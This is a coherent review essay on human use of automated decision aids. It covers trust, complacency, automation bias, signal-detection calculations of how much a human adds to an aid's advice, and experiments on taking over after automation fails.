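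If the same comparison governs the use of recommendations, a low opinion of an aid protects users as long as they have a higher opinion of their own ability. Wiczorek and Meyer (2019), in *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, tested this with 80 students who judged from the length of some bars whether simulated factory products were faulty. The students first worked alone and rated their confidence in their decisions from 1 to 5. Then they trained with an aid that recommended "sort out" or "pass", rated their trust in it on a similar scale, and made 200 decisions with its help. The aid was right 90% of the time for half the students and 70% for the other half. Within each half, only some students learned after every decision whether they had been right.

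Wiczorek and Meyer measured performance by sensitivity (*d′*), from signal detection theory. The theory represents the evidence about each product as a number that varies randomly around an average, which is higher for faulty products than for intact ones. Sensitivity is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations, and it is 0 for someone who can only guess. The students' sensitivity without an aid was 1.79, and their average confidence was 3.48.

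| Aid | Aid's own sensitivity | Trust after training | Sensitivity with the aid, no feedback | Sensitivity with the aid, feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right 90% of the time | 2.6 | 3.35 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| Right 70% of the time | 1.05 | 2.53 | 1.6 | 1.6 |

Students trusted the poor aid almost a point less than they trusted themselves, so by Lee and Moray's rule they should have ignored it. But they followed it to some extent, and did worse than they had alone. Their trust in it fell further, to 2.25, while they used it, so they seem to have noticed that it was poor.

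Students trusted the good aid about as much as they trusted themselves, although the aid was much better. Without feedback, they did not do significantly better with the aid than alone. Feedback helped, but they would still have done slightly better by following every recommendation.

Trust predicted behaviour to some extent. Students who trusted their aid more after training were more inclined to let products through when it recommended "pass" (a correlation of 0.31), but they were not more inclined to reject products when it recommended "sort out". Confidence did not correlate with either tendency.

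Wiczorek and Meyer conclude that their results don't support the idea that people compare trust with confidence, but their test has some weaknesses. They measured each attitude with a single question, and a 3 for trust in a machine may not mean the same as a 3 for confidence in one's own decisions. The task also differed from the one in the pasteurisation plant, where operators chose whether they or the machine would run a controller. The students could not hand over the inspection and could only decide how much to let a recommendation influence them. People may make these two decisions differently. If so, Lee and Moray's rule would apply only to systems that act and would not explain how people use recommendations.

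### Using an aid one does not trust

Wiczorek and Meyer suspect that the students thought of the aid as a teammate. Team members expect everyone to contribute something, no matter who is better at the job. That expectation would lead people to listen too much to a poor aid and too little to a good one. They cite an experiment on advice between people, in which experts accepted about 20% of the advice they got from novices, and even novices accepted no more than 40% of the advice they got. Wiczorek and Meyer proposed this explanation after seeing their results, so their own experiment does not test it.

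People seem to find it hard to disregard a recommendation, even one with no value. In Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, students decided whether a shape was closer to a circle or an ellipse. One of their aids was right in 50% of trials, no better than a coin toss. Students answered more slowly with this aid than with none, although they got feedback after every trial and could have learned to ignore it. An aid that was right in 82% of trials did not significantly change their overall speed.

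Zhang and colleagues may have understated how much people followed the better aid. They excluded four of the 36 students, judging that they were not engaging with the task, because these four mostly answered wrongly when that aid was wrong about a difficult shape. But students who relied heavily on the aid would also answer wrongly in those cases.

Use can also change while trust stays the same. In *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, Holland, Perry and Neyedli (2024) asked 80 people recruited online whether pictures contained more blue or more orange squares. The participants gave an answer, saw an aid's recommendation and could then change their answer. Over 300 trials, the aid's accuracy rose from 50% to 100% for half the participants and fell from 100% to 50% for the other half.

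Average trust did not change significantly in either group. But when the aid disagreed with them, people switched to its answer more often as it improved and less often as it got worse. The difference between these two trends was significant, though neither trend was significant on its own.

One possible reason is that people are wrong in a larger share of their disagreements with a better aid. Suppose someone is right 70% of the time and their errors are independent of the aid's. They would be right in 70% of their disagreements with an aid that is right half the time, but in none of their disagreements with an aid that is always right. People are probably less sure of their wrong answers, so they would switch more often with the better aid even if their opinion of it had not changed. If so, the participants were reacting to their own doubts, which happened to be a useful guide to when the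 aid was right.

*From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience* (Drnec, Marathe and colleagues, 2016) reviewed earlier research and found similar mismatches between reported trust and reliance. Some people reported high trust in a system but chose to work by hand. Others reported low trust but relied on a poor system anyway, particularly when they had a lot to do. A low rating therefore does little to protect busy users from a poor aid, since they may not have time to work without it.

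### Complacency and automation bias

The two forms of misuse are complacency and automation bias. Complacency is a failure to check, as when the controller too rarely looks at what an aid has done by itself. Automation bias affects how a person reaches a decision, as when the controller tells the pilot to turn just because the aid recommended it.

Automation bias can lead to two kinds of error. If an aid recommends a wrong turn and the operator carries it out, she makes an error of commission. If the aid fails to report a conflict and she does nothing as a result, she makes an error of omission. An error of omission is hard to tell apart from complacency, since both involve not looking at available information.

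*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reported the first experiment to show complacency affecting performance. Forty people used a desktop flight simulation for four 30-minute sessions. They had to keep the aircraft on track and manage its fuel by hand while an automated routine monitored the systems for malfunctions. They were also supposed to catch the malfunctions that the routine missed. For some participants, the routine caught a constant share of malfunctions, either high or low. For others, the share alternated between low and high every 10 minutes.

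After about 20 minutes, people using a routine with constant reliability detected far fewer of its failures than people using one whose reliability varied. But when Parasuraman and colleagues had people only monitor the routine, those people caught failures very efficiently, whether or not its reliability varied. So people could see the failures, and missed them only when they also had to fly and manage fuel.

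Parasuraman and Manzey's review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, explains complacency and automation bias as overlapping results of how people allocate attention. When several tasks compete for attention, people shift it away from the automated one and miss information that contradicts the system. The review reports that both problems affect experts as well as novices. Simple practice does not overcome complacency. Automation bias also occurs in teams, and training and instructions do not prevent it.

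On this account, ratings should be poor predictors of over-reliance. A user may sincerely report that an aid needs watching and then not watch it because another task has taken up their attention. The user's opinion of the aid has some influence on attention, since Lee's operators checked the controllers more often when they distrusted them, but the other tasks require attention whatever the user thinks of the aid.

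### When little checking is reasonable

A person who rarely checks a reliable system may be using their time sensibly. In 2000, Moray and Inagaki raised this objection to research on complacency. In a passage quoted in Aerossurance's *Complacency*, they wrote that to call behaviour complacent is "to blame the operator for failure to detect signals". But someone can miss a failure even when checking as often as they should.

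A simple calculation shows how. Suppose an operator checks a system every *T* hours. Each check costs *c* hours of work, the system fails *f* times per hour on average, and every hour that a failure goes unnoticed costs *k* hours of repairs. The operator spends *c*/*T* on checks per hour. Failures go unnoticed for *T*/2 on average, so they cost *kfT*/2 per hour. The total is lowest when

*T* = √(2*c*/(*kf*)).

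If a check takes 10 seconds, the system fails once in 100 hours and each hour a failure goes unnoticed adds ten hours of repairs, the operator should check about every 14 minutes. If the system fails once in 400 hours, they should check about every 28 minutes. If an experimenter then inserts a fault that is visible for five minutes, the operator who checks every 14 minutes has about a 35% chance of seeing it, and the one who checks every 28 minutes has about an 18% chance. Both would look complacent in a table of detection rates, although both are following the best schedule for the failure rate they believe the system has.

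The best interval between checks also gets longer when each check interferes more with other work. An operator who has to neglect the flight path to look at a gauge should check it less often than one who has nothing else to do. This would partly explain why people in the study by Parasuraman and colleagues missed failures only when they had other tasks.

People did worse with a steady routine than with a changing one, which is harder to explain with the rational account. Some people in the steady group had a routine that missed many malfunctions, so they had good reason to check it often. One possible reply is that checking a changing system also shows whether it is currently in a good or a bad period, while a person who has watched a steady system for 20 minutes has less to learn. This may justify some of the difference, but a person who already knows that a routine often fails still needs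 to look for the failures.

Missed failures alone therefore can't show whether someone was complacent. A researcher has to record how often the person checked and compare this with how often they should have checked, which depends on the error rate, the stakes, and the time and effort that checking takes. In a laboratory the stakes are usually small, which makes it hard to say how often the person should have checked.

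### What a person could add to good advice

Recommendations raise a similar question, because it is unclear how much a person should follow an aid unless we know how much their own judgement could add. Signal detection theory gives an exact answer for simple cases. Let the person's sensitivity be *h* and the aid's *a*, and let *x* and *y* be the evidence each has about a particular case, measured in standard deviations. If their errors are independent, the best way to combine the evidence is to give each source a weight equal to its sensitivity and add them up, which gives *hx* + *ay*. The average of this sum differs between the two kinds of case by *h*² + *a*², and its standard deviation is √(*h*² + *a*²). Dividing the first by the second gives the combined sensitivity:

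√(*h*² + *a*²).

If a person has a sensitivity of 1 and an aid has a sensitivity of 2, their combined sensitivity is √5, or about 2.24. If both kinds of case are equally common and the decision maker favours neither answer, the share of correct decisions is Φ(*d′*/2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The table shows this share for the person, for the aid, and for several ways of using them together.

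| How the decision is made | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| The person alone | 69% |
| The aid alone | 84% |
| The person keeps their own answer in half of all disagreements, chosen at random | 77% |
| The person gives the aid's recommendation exactly the right weight | 85% |
| The person sees the aid's evidence and combines it with their own exactly as above | 87% |

The person can improve on the aid's accuracy by at most about 3 percentage points. That would remove about one error in six, which is worthwhile where errors are serious. But a person who follows the aid in only half of their disagreements does 7 points worse than the aid alone, a loss more than twice the largest possible gain.

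The most a person can add also falls, from about 3 points to less than 1, when the aid shows only a recommendation. The person then cannot tell whether the evidence was strong or marginal, so they don't know when their own view should prevail. If the person and the aid decided separately, they would disagree in about 37 cases out of 100, and the aid would be right in 26 of those. An ideal user who is kept in the loop still accepts about 97 recommendations out of 100, and is right in about 60% of the cases where they overrule one.

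People can contribute much more when they are about as good as the aid. If both have a sensitivity of 2, each is right 84% of the time, and the best combination is right 92% of the time. People contribute less when they make the same mistakes as the aid, which might happen if both judge the same blurred image. If the random errors in the person's evidence and the aid's have a correlation of 0.5, the person in the first example can add nothing, because the best weight for their evidence falls to zero. A person who has information the aid lacks is therefore more useful than one who looks at the same data again, even if the latter is more skilled.

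By the same calculation, if their errors were independent of the aid's, Wiczorek and Meyer's students could have made at most 92% of their decisions correctly with the good aid. Their actual sensitivities correspond to about 84% without feedback and 89% with it. With the poor aid, they could have reached 84% but achieved about 79%, compared with 81% without the aid.

An ideal user can gain something from any aid that is better than chance, if its errors are independent of the user's, by letting it decide close cases. Wiczorek and Meyer are therefore not quite right that the students should have ignored the poor aid because it could not improve their sensitivity. But the possible gain was only 2 or 3 points, and the students lost about that much by giving the aid too much weight, so ignoring it would have been good practical advice.

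### What people do with recommendations

Bartlett and McCarley (2021), in *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection*, compared people's use of an aid with the best possible use. Participants had to tell two kinds of case apart, either unaided or with an aid that was right 60%, 85% or 96% of the time. The two better aids improved their performance, but the 60% aid did not. However, people made nearly the best possible use of the 60% aid and used the most reliable ones very inefficiently.

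People tended to give the aids too little weight, which hardly matters when an aid deserves little weight. Suppose someone with a sensitivity of 1 ignored every recommendation and so was right 69% of the time. With the 60% aid, the best possible figure is 71%, so they would lose less than 2 percentage points. With the 96% aid, they would lose 27. Bartlett and McCarley's participants did not ignore the aids completely, but the example shows why giving an aid too little weight lowers accuracy more as the aid improves. A designer who makes an aid more accurate will therefore usually improve decisions by less than the new accuracy would allow.

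People give more weight to a more accurate aid. In *Automated decision aids*, Loft (2023) had participants decide whether aircraft were in conflict in a simulated air traffic control task, with an aid that was right either 75% or 95% of the time. Compared with working unaided, they were more accurate when the aid was right and made more errors when it was wrong. When they answered correctly despite wrong advice, they took longer than on comparable unaided decisions. They trusted the 95% aid more, and it affected their choices and response times more.

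To find out how the advice affected participants, Loft fitted an evidence accumulation model to their choices and response times. In such a model, a person gathers evidence for each possible answer over time and responds once the evidence for one reaches a threshold. Advice can affect how the person processes the display, in which case the aid works as an advisor. It can also count directly as evidence for an answer. Participants mostly used the 75% aid as an advisor, but the 95% aid's recommendations counted directly as evidence. This direct effect was larger in people who trusted the aid more.

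The participants with the better aid still gave the final response, so by the usual definitions they were working at the recommendation level. But the aid had taken over part of the decision. Designers can't ensure that a person examines each case independently just by leaving the final response to them.

This direct influence may be justified. In the ideal calculation, a recommendation is weighted in proportion to the logarithm of the odds that it is right. Those odds are 19 to 1 for the 95% aid and 3 to 1 for the 75% aid, so the first should get about 2.7 times as much weight. Additional errors after wrong advice do not prove that people relied on the aid too much, because even an ideal user makes them. The ideal user in the earlier example, who gets bare recommendations from an aid that is right 84% of the time, is wrong in 88% of the cases where the aid is wrong, compared with 31% of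 the same cases when working alone. The user accepts those errors because following the aid helps far more often than it hurts.

This complicates any study that measures automation bias by how often people follow wrong advice. In Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), *What is Human in Judgment?*, 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point identified aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of the wings and tail. After each answer they usually received a recommendation, supposedly from either an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers compared them with 702 members of the public from nine countries who had done the same task, all of whom had attended university and were 25 or younger.

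| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Trust in AI, from 0 to 1 | 0.61 | 0.59 |
| Switched to a wrong AI recommendation, as a share of easier trials with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Estimated chance of following the AI when its advice was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The last row comes from a statistical model that adjusts for age, sex, practice score, and experience of and trust in AI. Cadets were less than half as likely as the public to follow wrong advice, although they trusted AI about as much. Trust did not significantly predict who would follow wrong advice, which is further evidence that a person's general opinion of a technology is a poor predictor of how they will use it.

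Cadets also responded more than the public to descriptions of their advisor. Before each recommendation, Kahn and colleagues told participants either that the source had extensive testing and training or that its testing and training were still under way. Cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of trials with the first description and 4.6% with the second. The public changed theirs in 11.7% and 11.4%. Cadets made reasonable use of the descriptions, but these were misleading. The experimenters chose at random whether each recommendation was right, so the source described as well tested was no more accurate than the other.

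The public's practice scores suggest another explanation for the difference. They scored 52%, which is close to guessing when there are two possible answers, and someone who is guessing has good reason to accept advice from a well-tested source. Adjusting for practice scores makes this less likely to explain the whole difference, but five practice trials are too few to measure skill well.

Kahn and colleagues also studied the opposite mistake, rejecting correct advice. They cite the USS *Vincennes*, a US warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected this. They report that cadets in the experiment rejected correct AI advice in 44.4% of trials and the public in 45.1%. They conclude that both groups were much more likely to reject good advice than to accept bad advice.

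The way they counted trials makes this conclusion doubtful. They describe their analysis as covering cases where the advice contradicted a person's first answer. But each cadet had five easier trials, and four of the nine experimental conditions involved AI advice, so the 236 cadets should have had about 524 easier trials with AI advice. The percentages for cadets are out of 516, so they seem to include trials where the first answer already agreed with the advice. A cadet who was right from the start and kept her answer would then count as having rejected the AI, so the true rate of rejection could be much lower.

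Kahn and colleagues suggest that the cadets' education, which includes training in the use of AI, may have protected them from automation bias, but acknowledge they cannot prove it. The public survey took place in 2022 and the cadet survey in 2025, and AI tools became much more familiar in between. Their suggestion also conflicts with Parasuraman and Manzey's conclusion that training does not prevent automation bias. Both could be right if training helps people who can give a recommendation their full attention. The cadets had only a few seconds to look at each aircraft, but they identified one at a time and did not have to manage a flight path or fuel as they did so.

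## Detecting failures and taking over when the system does more

The West Point cadets had to give an answer for every aircraft, so they had to think about each one whether or not they followed the advice. Someone who supervises a system that acts may have nothing to decide for hours, then have to decide quickly because the system has failed. The difficulty of taking over in this way is called the out-of-the-loop problem, and it is the main argument for limiting automation to recommendations. If the problem is small, or if recommendations already cause it, users who prefer an aid that acts give up less than designers think.

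### From watching to taking over

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) explains how the problem arises in process plants, where operators monitor automatic controls and take over in abnormal conditions. Bainbridge observed that designers who think operators are unreliable automate as much as they can, leaving operators with the tasks the designers do not know how to automate. Those tasks are mostly monitoring and taking over, and both are harder for someone who no longer controls the process.

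Suppose an aid resolves every conflict in a controller's sector by itself for two hours, and then stops. If she had been doing the work herself, she would have in mind the results of her earlier predictions and decisions, such as that the northern aircraft will be clear in four minutes. Bainbridge argues that operators rely on this kind of knowledge more than on raw readings, and that it takes time to build up. Manual operators might arrive in the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. A controller who only supervises the aid sees the same readings but has less reason to predict anything from them. She begins to process the information passively, and her situation awareness weakens.

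The operator may also notice the failure late. Bainbridge cites vigilance research which found that after about half an hour of watching a display where very little happens, even highly motivated people no longer notice changes reliably. Participants in Parasuraman and colleagues' study caught failures efficiently when they had nothing else to do, but their sessions lasted only 30 minutes. An alarm can monitor for failures instead, though somebody then has to notice when the alarm stops working. Automatic control can also hide a fault by compensating for it. If a tank leaks slowly and the controls let in more water, the level looks normal until the inlet valve is fully open and can no longer keep up with the leak.

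Once the controller knows something is wrong, she has to work out what it is from very little information. Bainbridge points out that people retrieve knowledge less easily when they seldom use it, so a diagnosis that was once routine may now take effort. If the situation is urgent, she has to act before she understands it.

Her skill at controlling the process by hand may have declined too. Experienced operators move a process to a new level smoothly, with few adjustments, while beginners overshoot and correct. An operator who has only watched for a long time may have become a beginner again. She then also has to work out whether an odd reading comes from the fault or from her own clumsy correction. And she takes over when the process is behaving abnormally and needs more skill than usual.

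Awareness of the current state can fade within minutes, while a practised skill may take months to decline. An experiment that lasts an afternoon can therefore test for loss of awareness much better than for loss of skill.

Bainbridge's argument also applies to recommendations. She writes that people react more slowly when they follow advice than when they work out the actions themselves, and that their actions are less well integrated. They also get no practice in working out what to do. An aid that recommends instructions might therefore keep the controller practised in radioing them but not in choosing them. Bainbridge reasoned from scattered studies of industrial work and did not compare levels of automation.

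She also gives an early sign that operators may not welcome a system that acts. She knew of one automated plant where operators would go back to manual control at night unless a manager was there. She thought people want to know they could take over if they had to, and that without this knowledge the job is boring but carries a lot of responsibility.

### An expert system that failed

Endsley and Kiris (1995) tested the connection between situation awareness and taking over after a failure. People did a navigation task with help from an expert system, a program that applies stored knowledge to reach decisions. They had different amounts of control over the system, which then failed. Low situation awareness was associated with slower decisions after the failure, and awareness depended on how much control people had before it. Endsley and Kiris concluded that the most likely cause was the shift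 from active to passive processing.

The meta-analysis of 18 experiments that Jamieson and Skraaning criticised includes this experiment and reports its results as Kendall's tau. Tau was −0.84 for awareness and also for performance after the failure, so both tended to get worse with more automation. For workload, tau was 0. People apparently did not find the work easier as the system did more, so how hard it felt would not have warned them that they were less ready to take over.

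The results do not prove that lost awareness slowed people's decisions, because both changes could have a common cause, such as less practice at making the decisions. They also give little support to the idea that asking for approval keeps people involved, since *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) reports the greatest slowdown in a group whose expert system acted only with their approval.

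### Three aids for a space capsule

Manzey and colleagues compared aids at three stages of the same task. They trained 56 engineering students to supervise a simulated life-support system that kept the air in a space capsule breathable. When an alarm came on, the student had to identify the fault, order the right repair, and control the affected part of the system by hand during the 60 seconds the repair took. Students also had to record the carbon dioxide level every minute and click an icon whenever it appeared.

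One group of 14 worked without an aid throughout. The other three groups, also of 14, had an aid for part of the experiment:

- **Analysis:** The aid diagnosed the fault, and the student planned and carried out the response.
- **Recommendation:** The aid also listed the actions to take, and the student carried them out.
- **Action on approval:** The aid carried out the actions itself once the student had confirmed the diagnosis and plan.

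The experiment had five 40-minute blocks. Everyone worked manually in the first and last blocks, and the three groups used their aids in the middle three. Each block had six faults, and the aids diagnosed all of them correctly. In the fourth block, the researchers added a seventh fault that the aids diagnosed wrongly. They had warned the students that the aids were not perfect and told them to check each diagnosis.

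| | Analysis | Recommendation | Action on approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to identify a fault | 28.3 s | 28.5 s | 20.9 s |
| Time oxygen was out of range during faults | 143 s | 138 s | 103 s |
| Students who followed the wrong diagnosis | 6 of 14 | 7 of 14 | 5 of 14 |
| Manual control of faults afterwards, compared with before | Better | Better | Slightly worse |

While the aids worked, the one that acted was the most useful. Its users' workload fell the most, and they got better at recording carbon dioxide as soon as they received the aid, while the other two groups improved more slowly. Adding recommended actions to a diagnosis made almost no difference to speed or oxygen control. The experiment covered the range of levels needed to test the strong claim, but Manzey and colleagues did not ask students how beneficial the aids were. If ratings had followed performance, they would have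 supported the weak claim and shown no dip.

All three aids gave the same diagnoses, but one group identified faults faster. Manzey and colleagues attribute this to how the students checked. Some complicated faults had two possible causes, which students could tell apart only by changing a setting and seeing what happened. Students whose aid acted for them tended to skip this step. They had stopped intervening in the system after the diagnosis, and seem to have stopped doing so before it too.

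The loss appeared in the last block and was limited to the skill that the aid had replaced. Students who had used the analysis or recommending aid controlled the system better during faults than they had at the start, because they had been practising. Those whose aid had acted for them did slightly worse than at the start. But they were no worse than the others at diagnosis, which they had kept practising by checking the aid's conclusions.

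The evidence for this loss is weak, as Manzey and colleagues themselves say. The loss was statistically significant when they combined the two groups that had carried out their own actions and compared them with the third. The students were also still learning, so two hours with the aid mainly deprived them of practice. This differs from a veteran losing a skill, although that loss would presumably also start with a lack of practice.

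On this evidence, a recommending aid protects a person's ability to carry out actions. The experiment fits with *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, in which people recovered less well from failures when the computer had been carrying out the actions. But half of the students with the recommending aid accepted its wrong diagnosis, while 13 of the 14 students without an aid identified the same fault correctly. With groups this small, the differences among the three aids could easily be due to chance.

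Earlier work by Lorenz and colleagues with much the same task compared an aid that recommended actions with one that acted unless the user vetoed it, and had a different result. After the automation failed completely, users of the second aid did better. As Manzey and colleagues describe it, these users had spent more time checking diagnoses, possibly because the aid gave them a fixed time in which to veto. They could not approve early, so skipping the check would not have saved time. Strong practice effects make the result hard to interpret, but it suggests that the pace of an aid can matter as much as its level of automation.

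### Checking without taking anything in

Of the 18 students who followed the wrong diagnosis, 11 had opened every reading they needed to see that it was wrong. They spent no longer on each reading than they had when the aid was right. Students who caught the error spent noticeably longer on each one, as though they had seen that something did not fit. Manzey and colleagues suspected that the 11 had looked at the numbers without really processing them.

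They tested this in a follow-up with 88 other students, who all used the aid that acted on approval. At the end of the session, the aid gave a wrong diagnosis. As soon as a student accepted or rejected it, the researchers stopped the simulation and asked what the readings had been. Eleven students accepted the diagnosis, six of them without checking everything. The other five had checked everything, but four of them could not recall the readings correctly. Three of those four reported a normal nitrogen flow, which would have fitted the wrong diagnosis, when the flow was actually much lower. Only one student knew about the contradiction and followed the aid anyway. Among the 77 who rejected the diagnosis, four had trouble recalling the readings.

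The numbers are very small, and people who have just made a mistake may misremember what they saw. Still, the result is a problem for judging people's involvement from a log of their actions, because by that measure nearly half of the students who made the error had checked the aid perfectly. Requiring those students to open every reading before approving an action would not have helped them.

Seeing one wrong diagnosis made students less likely to accept another. Of the 44 students who saw a wrong diagnosis at the beginning of the session, only 2 accepted the wrong one at the end, compared with 9 of the 44 who had seen only correct diagnoses until then. Whether the aid had been right 5 or 20 times before the final failure made no significant difference.

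The early failure also affected trust and checking differently. Trust fell sharply and took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover. Even after their trust had largely returned, students who had seen a failure checked 97% of the necessary readings, compared with 92% for students who had not. Measuring only trust would have missed this lasting effect on checking.

### Drivers and visible failures

A driving simulator study found nearly the reverse pattern. In *How Can I Trust You?* (Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek, 2025), 40 people used a car that steered and kept its speed on a motorway while they were free to watch videos. After two drives without a serious failure, the car swerved strongly into the next lane for about 20 seconds at a time, either early or late in a third drive. Drivers rated their trust eight times during each drive.

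Trust fell immediately after the failure, then recovered fully over time. It made no difference whether the failure came early or late. The drivers watched the road more as soon as the car began to swerve but watched it less again as soon as the swerving ended, so they had apparently learned nothing lasting about how much to watch.

One possible reason for the difference is that when a car swerves, the driver can see the failure begin and end. A wrong diagnosis looks just like a correct one until someone checks it, so a student who has seen one has a reason to check all the rest. If so, seeing a failure improves later checking mainly when the next failure would be hard to notice. Neither experiment tested this, and the tasks differed in many other ways.

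Ebinger and colleagues also found that drivers adjusted sensibly to risk. In heavy rain, with slight swerves and money supposedly at stake, they trusted the car less, watched the road more and took over more often than in sunshine. They did better than one would expect from the out-of-the-loop argument, but that argument mainly concerns failures that come without a warning as visible as rain.

George, Suryana and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, studied failures that came without an alarm. Their 24 participants used a simulated car that overtook slower traffic on a country road. In every automated drive, the car steered towards a motorcyclist as if it had not detected them, and only the driver could prevent the crash. In some drives, the driver and the automation steered together, and each could sense the other's force through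 the wheel. In others, the automation stopped steering when the driver applied more than a small force to the wheel, and began to take back control about a second after the driver relaxed.

The harder the driver and the automation worked against each other, the less drivers felt that the car understood them. They complained when the car resisted their steering, but felt more in control when it gently guided them in the direction they already wanted to go. A person who has detected a failure and knows what to do may therefore still have to struggle against the system to take over.

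The researchers had told the drivers in this experiment that the car might miss objects and cause a collision, so its failures were not a surprise, and by the third or fourth motorcyclist the drivers must have been looking for one. George and colleagues describe their findings as preliminary because they had few participants, mostly young people from one university. The experiment is better evidence of how it feels to take over than of whether people who have stopped paying attention can do so in time.

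### Where the losses begin

Single experiments disagree, so it helps to combine them. The meta-analysis covered studies that compared at least two degrees of automation. The researchers ranked each aid by its degree of automation, with manual work at 0. Then they ranked the results at each level, giving two levels the same rank if the difference between them was not statistically significant. They calculated Kendall's tau between the two sets of ranks for each experiment and averaged the values.

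| Measure | Experiments | Average tau |
|---|---|---|
| Main task, automation working | 16 | 0.51 |
| Main task by hand, after the automation broke down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

With more automation, people performed better while it worked and worse after it broke down. The improvement is more certain than the decline. Of the nine experiments on breakdowns, five found that performance fell as automation increased, three found practically no relationship and one found a modest improvement.

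The evidence for the workload result is weaker than the researchers report. They give a *p* value of about 0.05, but their test statistic, −1.28 across 12 experiments, corresponds to about 0.11 in the one-sided test they used. The awareness figure also combines different measures, because the researchers treated incomplete checking and following wrong advice as signs of lost awareness. Manzey and colleagues' comparison of three aids contributes −0.71, although it did not test what the students were aware of.

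The researchers report that performance after a breakdown is most likely to suffer when an aid goes beyond analysing information and starts to select actions, which is the step from an informational aid to a recommending one. In a separate analysis of six experiments whose aids spanned this boundary, average tau was 0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a breakdown.

But only two of those six experiments, both by Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, measured performance after a breakdown. Tau was −1 in one and −0.82 in the other, the space capsule experiment, where the loss did not begin at the boundary. Students with the recommending aid improved as much as those with the analysis aid, and only those whose aid carried out the actions ended up worse off.

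Tau cannot show this, because it measures only the overall trend. With three aids there are three pairs to compare. If no two aids have the same degree, the formula is

tau = (pairs that rise − pairs that fall) / √(all pairs × pairs without a tie).

In the space capsule experiment, performance was the same with the two lower-level aids and worse with the highest, which gives (0 − 2)/√(3 × 2) = −0.82. The result would also have been −0.82 if performance had dropped with the recommending aid and stayed equally low with the acting one. The coefficient therefore doesn't show whether the drop came when the aid made recommendations or only when it acted.

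Better evidence that automated recommendations can harm performance comes from cases where the advice was wrong. Manzey and colleagues describe an experiment by Sarter and Schroeder in which pilots dealt with ice on the aircraft. One aid indicated whether the ice was on the wing or the tail, and the other also recommended what to do. Compared with having no aid, both improved pilots' decisions when the aid was right and worsened them when it was wrong, and the recommending aid did more harm. Pilots followed it even when they could feel that the aircraft was behaving differently. In a simulated command-and-control task, Rovira and colleagues likewise found that accuracy fell most when a wrong aid had recommended one specific decision.

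The space capsule experiments tested what happens when an aid breaks down and leaves people to do the job themselves, while the pilot experiments tested what happens when it keeps working but is wrong. The capsule results suggest that an aid that makes recommendations leaves people reasonably well prepared for a breakdown. The pilots' results suggest that such an aid makes people more vulnerable to wrong answers than one that only informs them. Designers who choose recommendations to keep people in the loop may therefore not protect them against the aid's errors.

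### Students in laboratories and operators in plants

Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that such results apply to trained operators in realistic plants. In their own study, licensed nuclear operators understood their plant better with more automation. Their objection applies especially to the experiments on breakdowns. Of the nine in the meta-analysis, eight used students, and the only one that used professionals, who were air traffic controllers, found no difference between levels of automation.

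The meta-analysis reports that the pattern did not depend on whether participants were experts or novices. But it included only one experiment on professionals after a breakdown, so it could hardly have detected a difference. The icing experiment with pilots shows that professionals can suffer from wrong recommendations, but those are a different kind of failure from a breakdown.

Manzey and colleagues accept that the laboratory differs from the plant but draw the opposite conclusion. In real work, automation affects skill over months and years, while an experiment has to produce those effects within hours. The small losses in their last block might therefore understate what happens to people who use such an aid for a decade.

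Bainbridge's 1983 paper suggests another reason not to be too reassured by skilled operators. Former manual operators supervised many of the new automated systems at the time, and she worried that these systems depended on skills that later generations would not have. An operator who spent ten years controlling a plant by hand may take over easily in a simulator, whatever the level of automation, but a successor who has only ever supervised might not. To test this, researchers would have to compare operators with the same years of service but different amounts of manual practice.

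These replies are reasons to suspect that the problem is larger in practice, but they do not measure it. It is still uncertain how much worse professionals are at taking over after using an aid that acts than after using one that recommends.

### What a missed error has to cost

Even if an acting aid makes people worse at catching errors, it may save enough time to be worth using. In an invented example, a system makes 1,000 decisions, and 20 are wrong. With a recommending aid, the user spends 12 seconds on each decision and catches 60% of the errors. With an acting aid, the user spends 2 seconds on each and catches 20%.

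| | Recommending | Acting |
|---|---|---|
| User's time | 12,000 s | 2,000 s |
| Errors caught | 12 | 4 |
| Errors missed | 8 | 16 |

The recommending aid takes 10,000 seconds more than the acting aid and prevents 8 more errors, which is 1,250 seconds, or about 21 minutes, per extra error prevented. It is worth using if a missed error is worse than 21 minutes of extra work. A wrongly filed invoice might take five minutes to correct, so the acting aid would be better. Preventing a wrong turn for an aircraft would clearly be worth 21 minutes.

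More generally, let *t* be the extra time per decision with the recommending aid, *e* the share of decisions the system gets wrong, and *g* the difference between the shares of errors that users catch. The break-even cost of a missed error is

*t*/(*eg*) = 10/(0.02 × 0.4) = 1,250 seconds.

As the system improves, the recommending aid gets harder to justify. If the system made only 2 errors in 1,000 decisions, the break-even loss would be 12,500 seconds, or about three and a half hours. People might pay less attention to a system that rarely errs. But even if users of the acting aid caught only 5% of errors and users of the recommending aid still caught 60%, the break-even loss would be about two and a half hours.

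Slow recovery strengthens the case for recommendations. Suppose a missed error takes 300 seconds longer to correct under the acting aid, because the user has lost track of the situation and must work out what happened. The 16 errors missed with that aid then take an additional 4,800 seconds to correct, and the break-even point falls from 1,250 seconds to 650.

The case for recommending depends entirely on *g* being positive. It was positive in the submarine experiment, where people detected a failure more often when they classified the vessels themselves. In the space capsule, however, 7 of 14 students caught the recommending aid's wrong diagnosis, while 9 of 14 caught the one from the aid that acted on approval. If users catch no more errors with recommendations, the extra 10,000 seconds prevent nothing, and it doesn't matter how serious an error would be. A designer who wants to defend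 a recommending aid should therefore measure how many errors its users catch, because making the final decision may not help them notice more.

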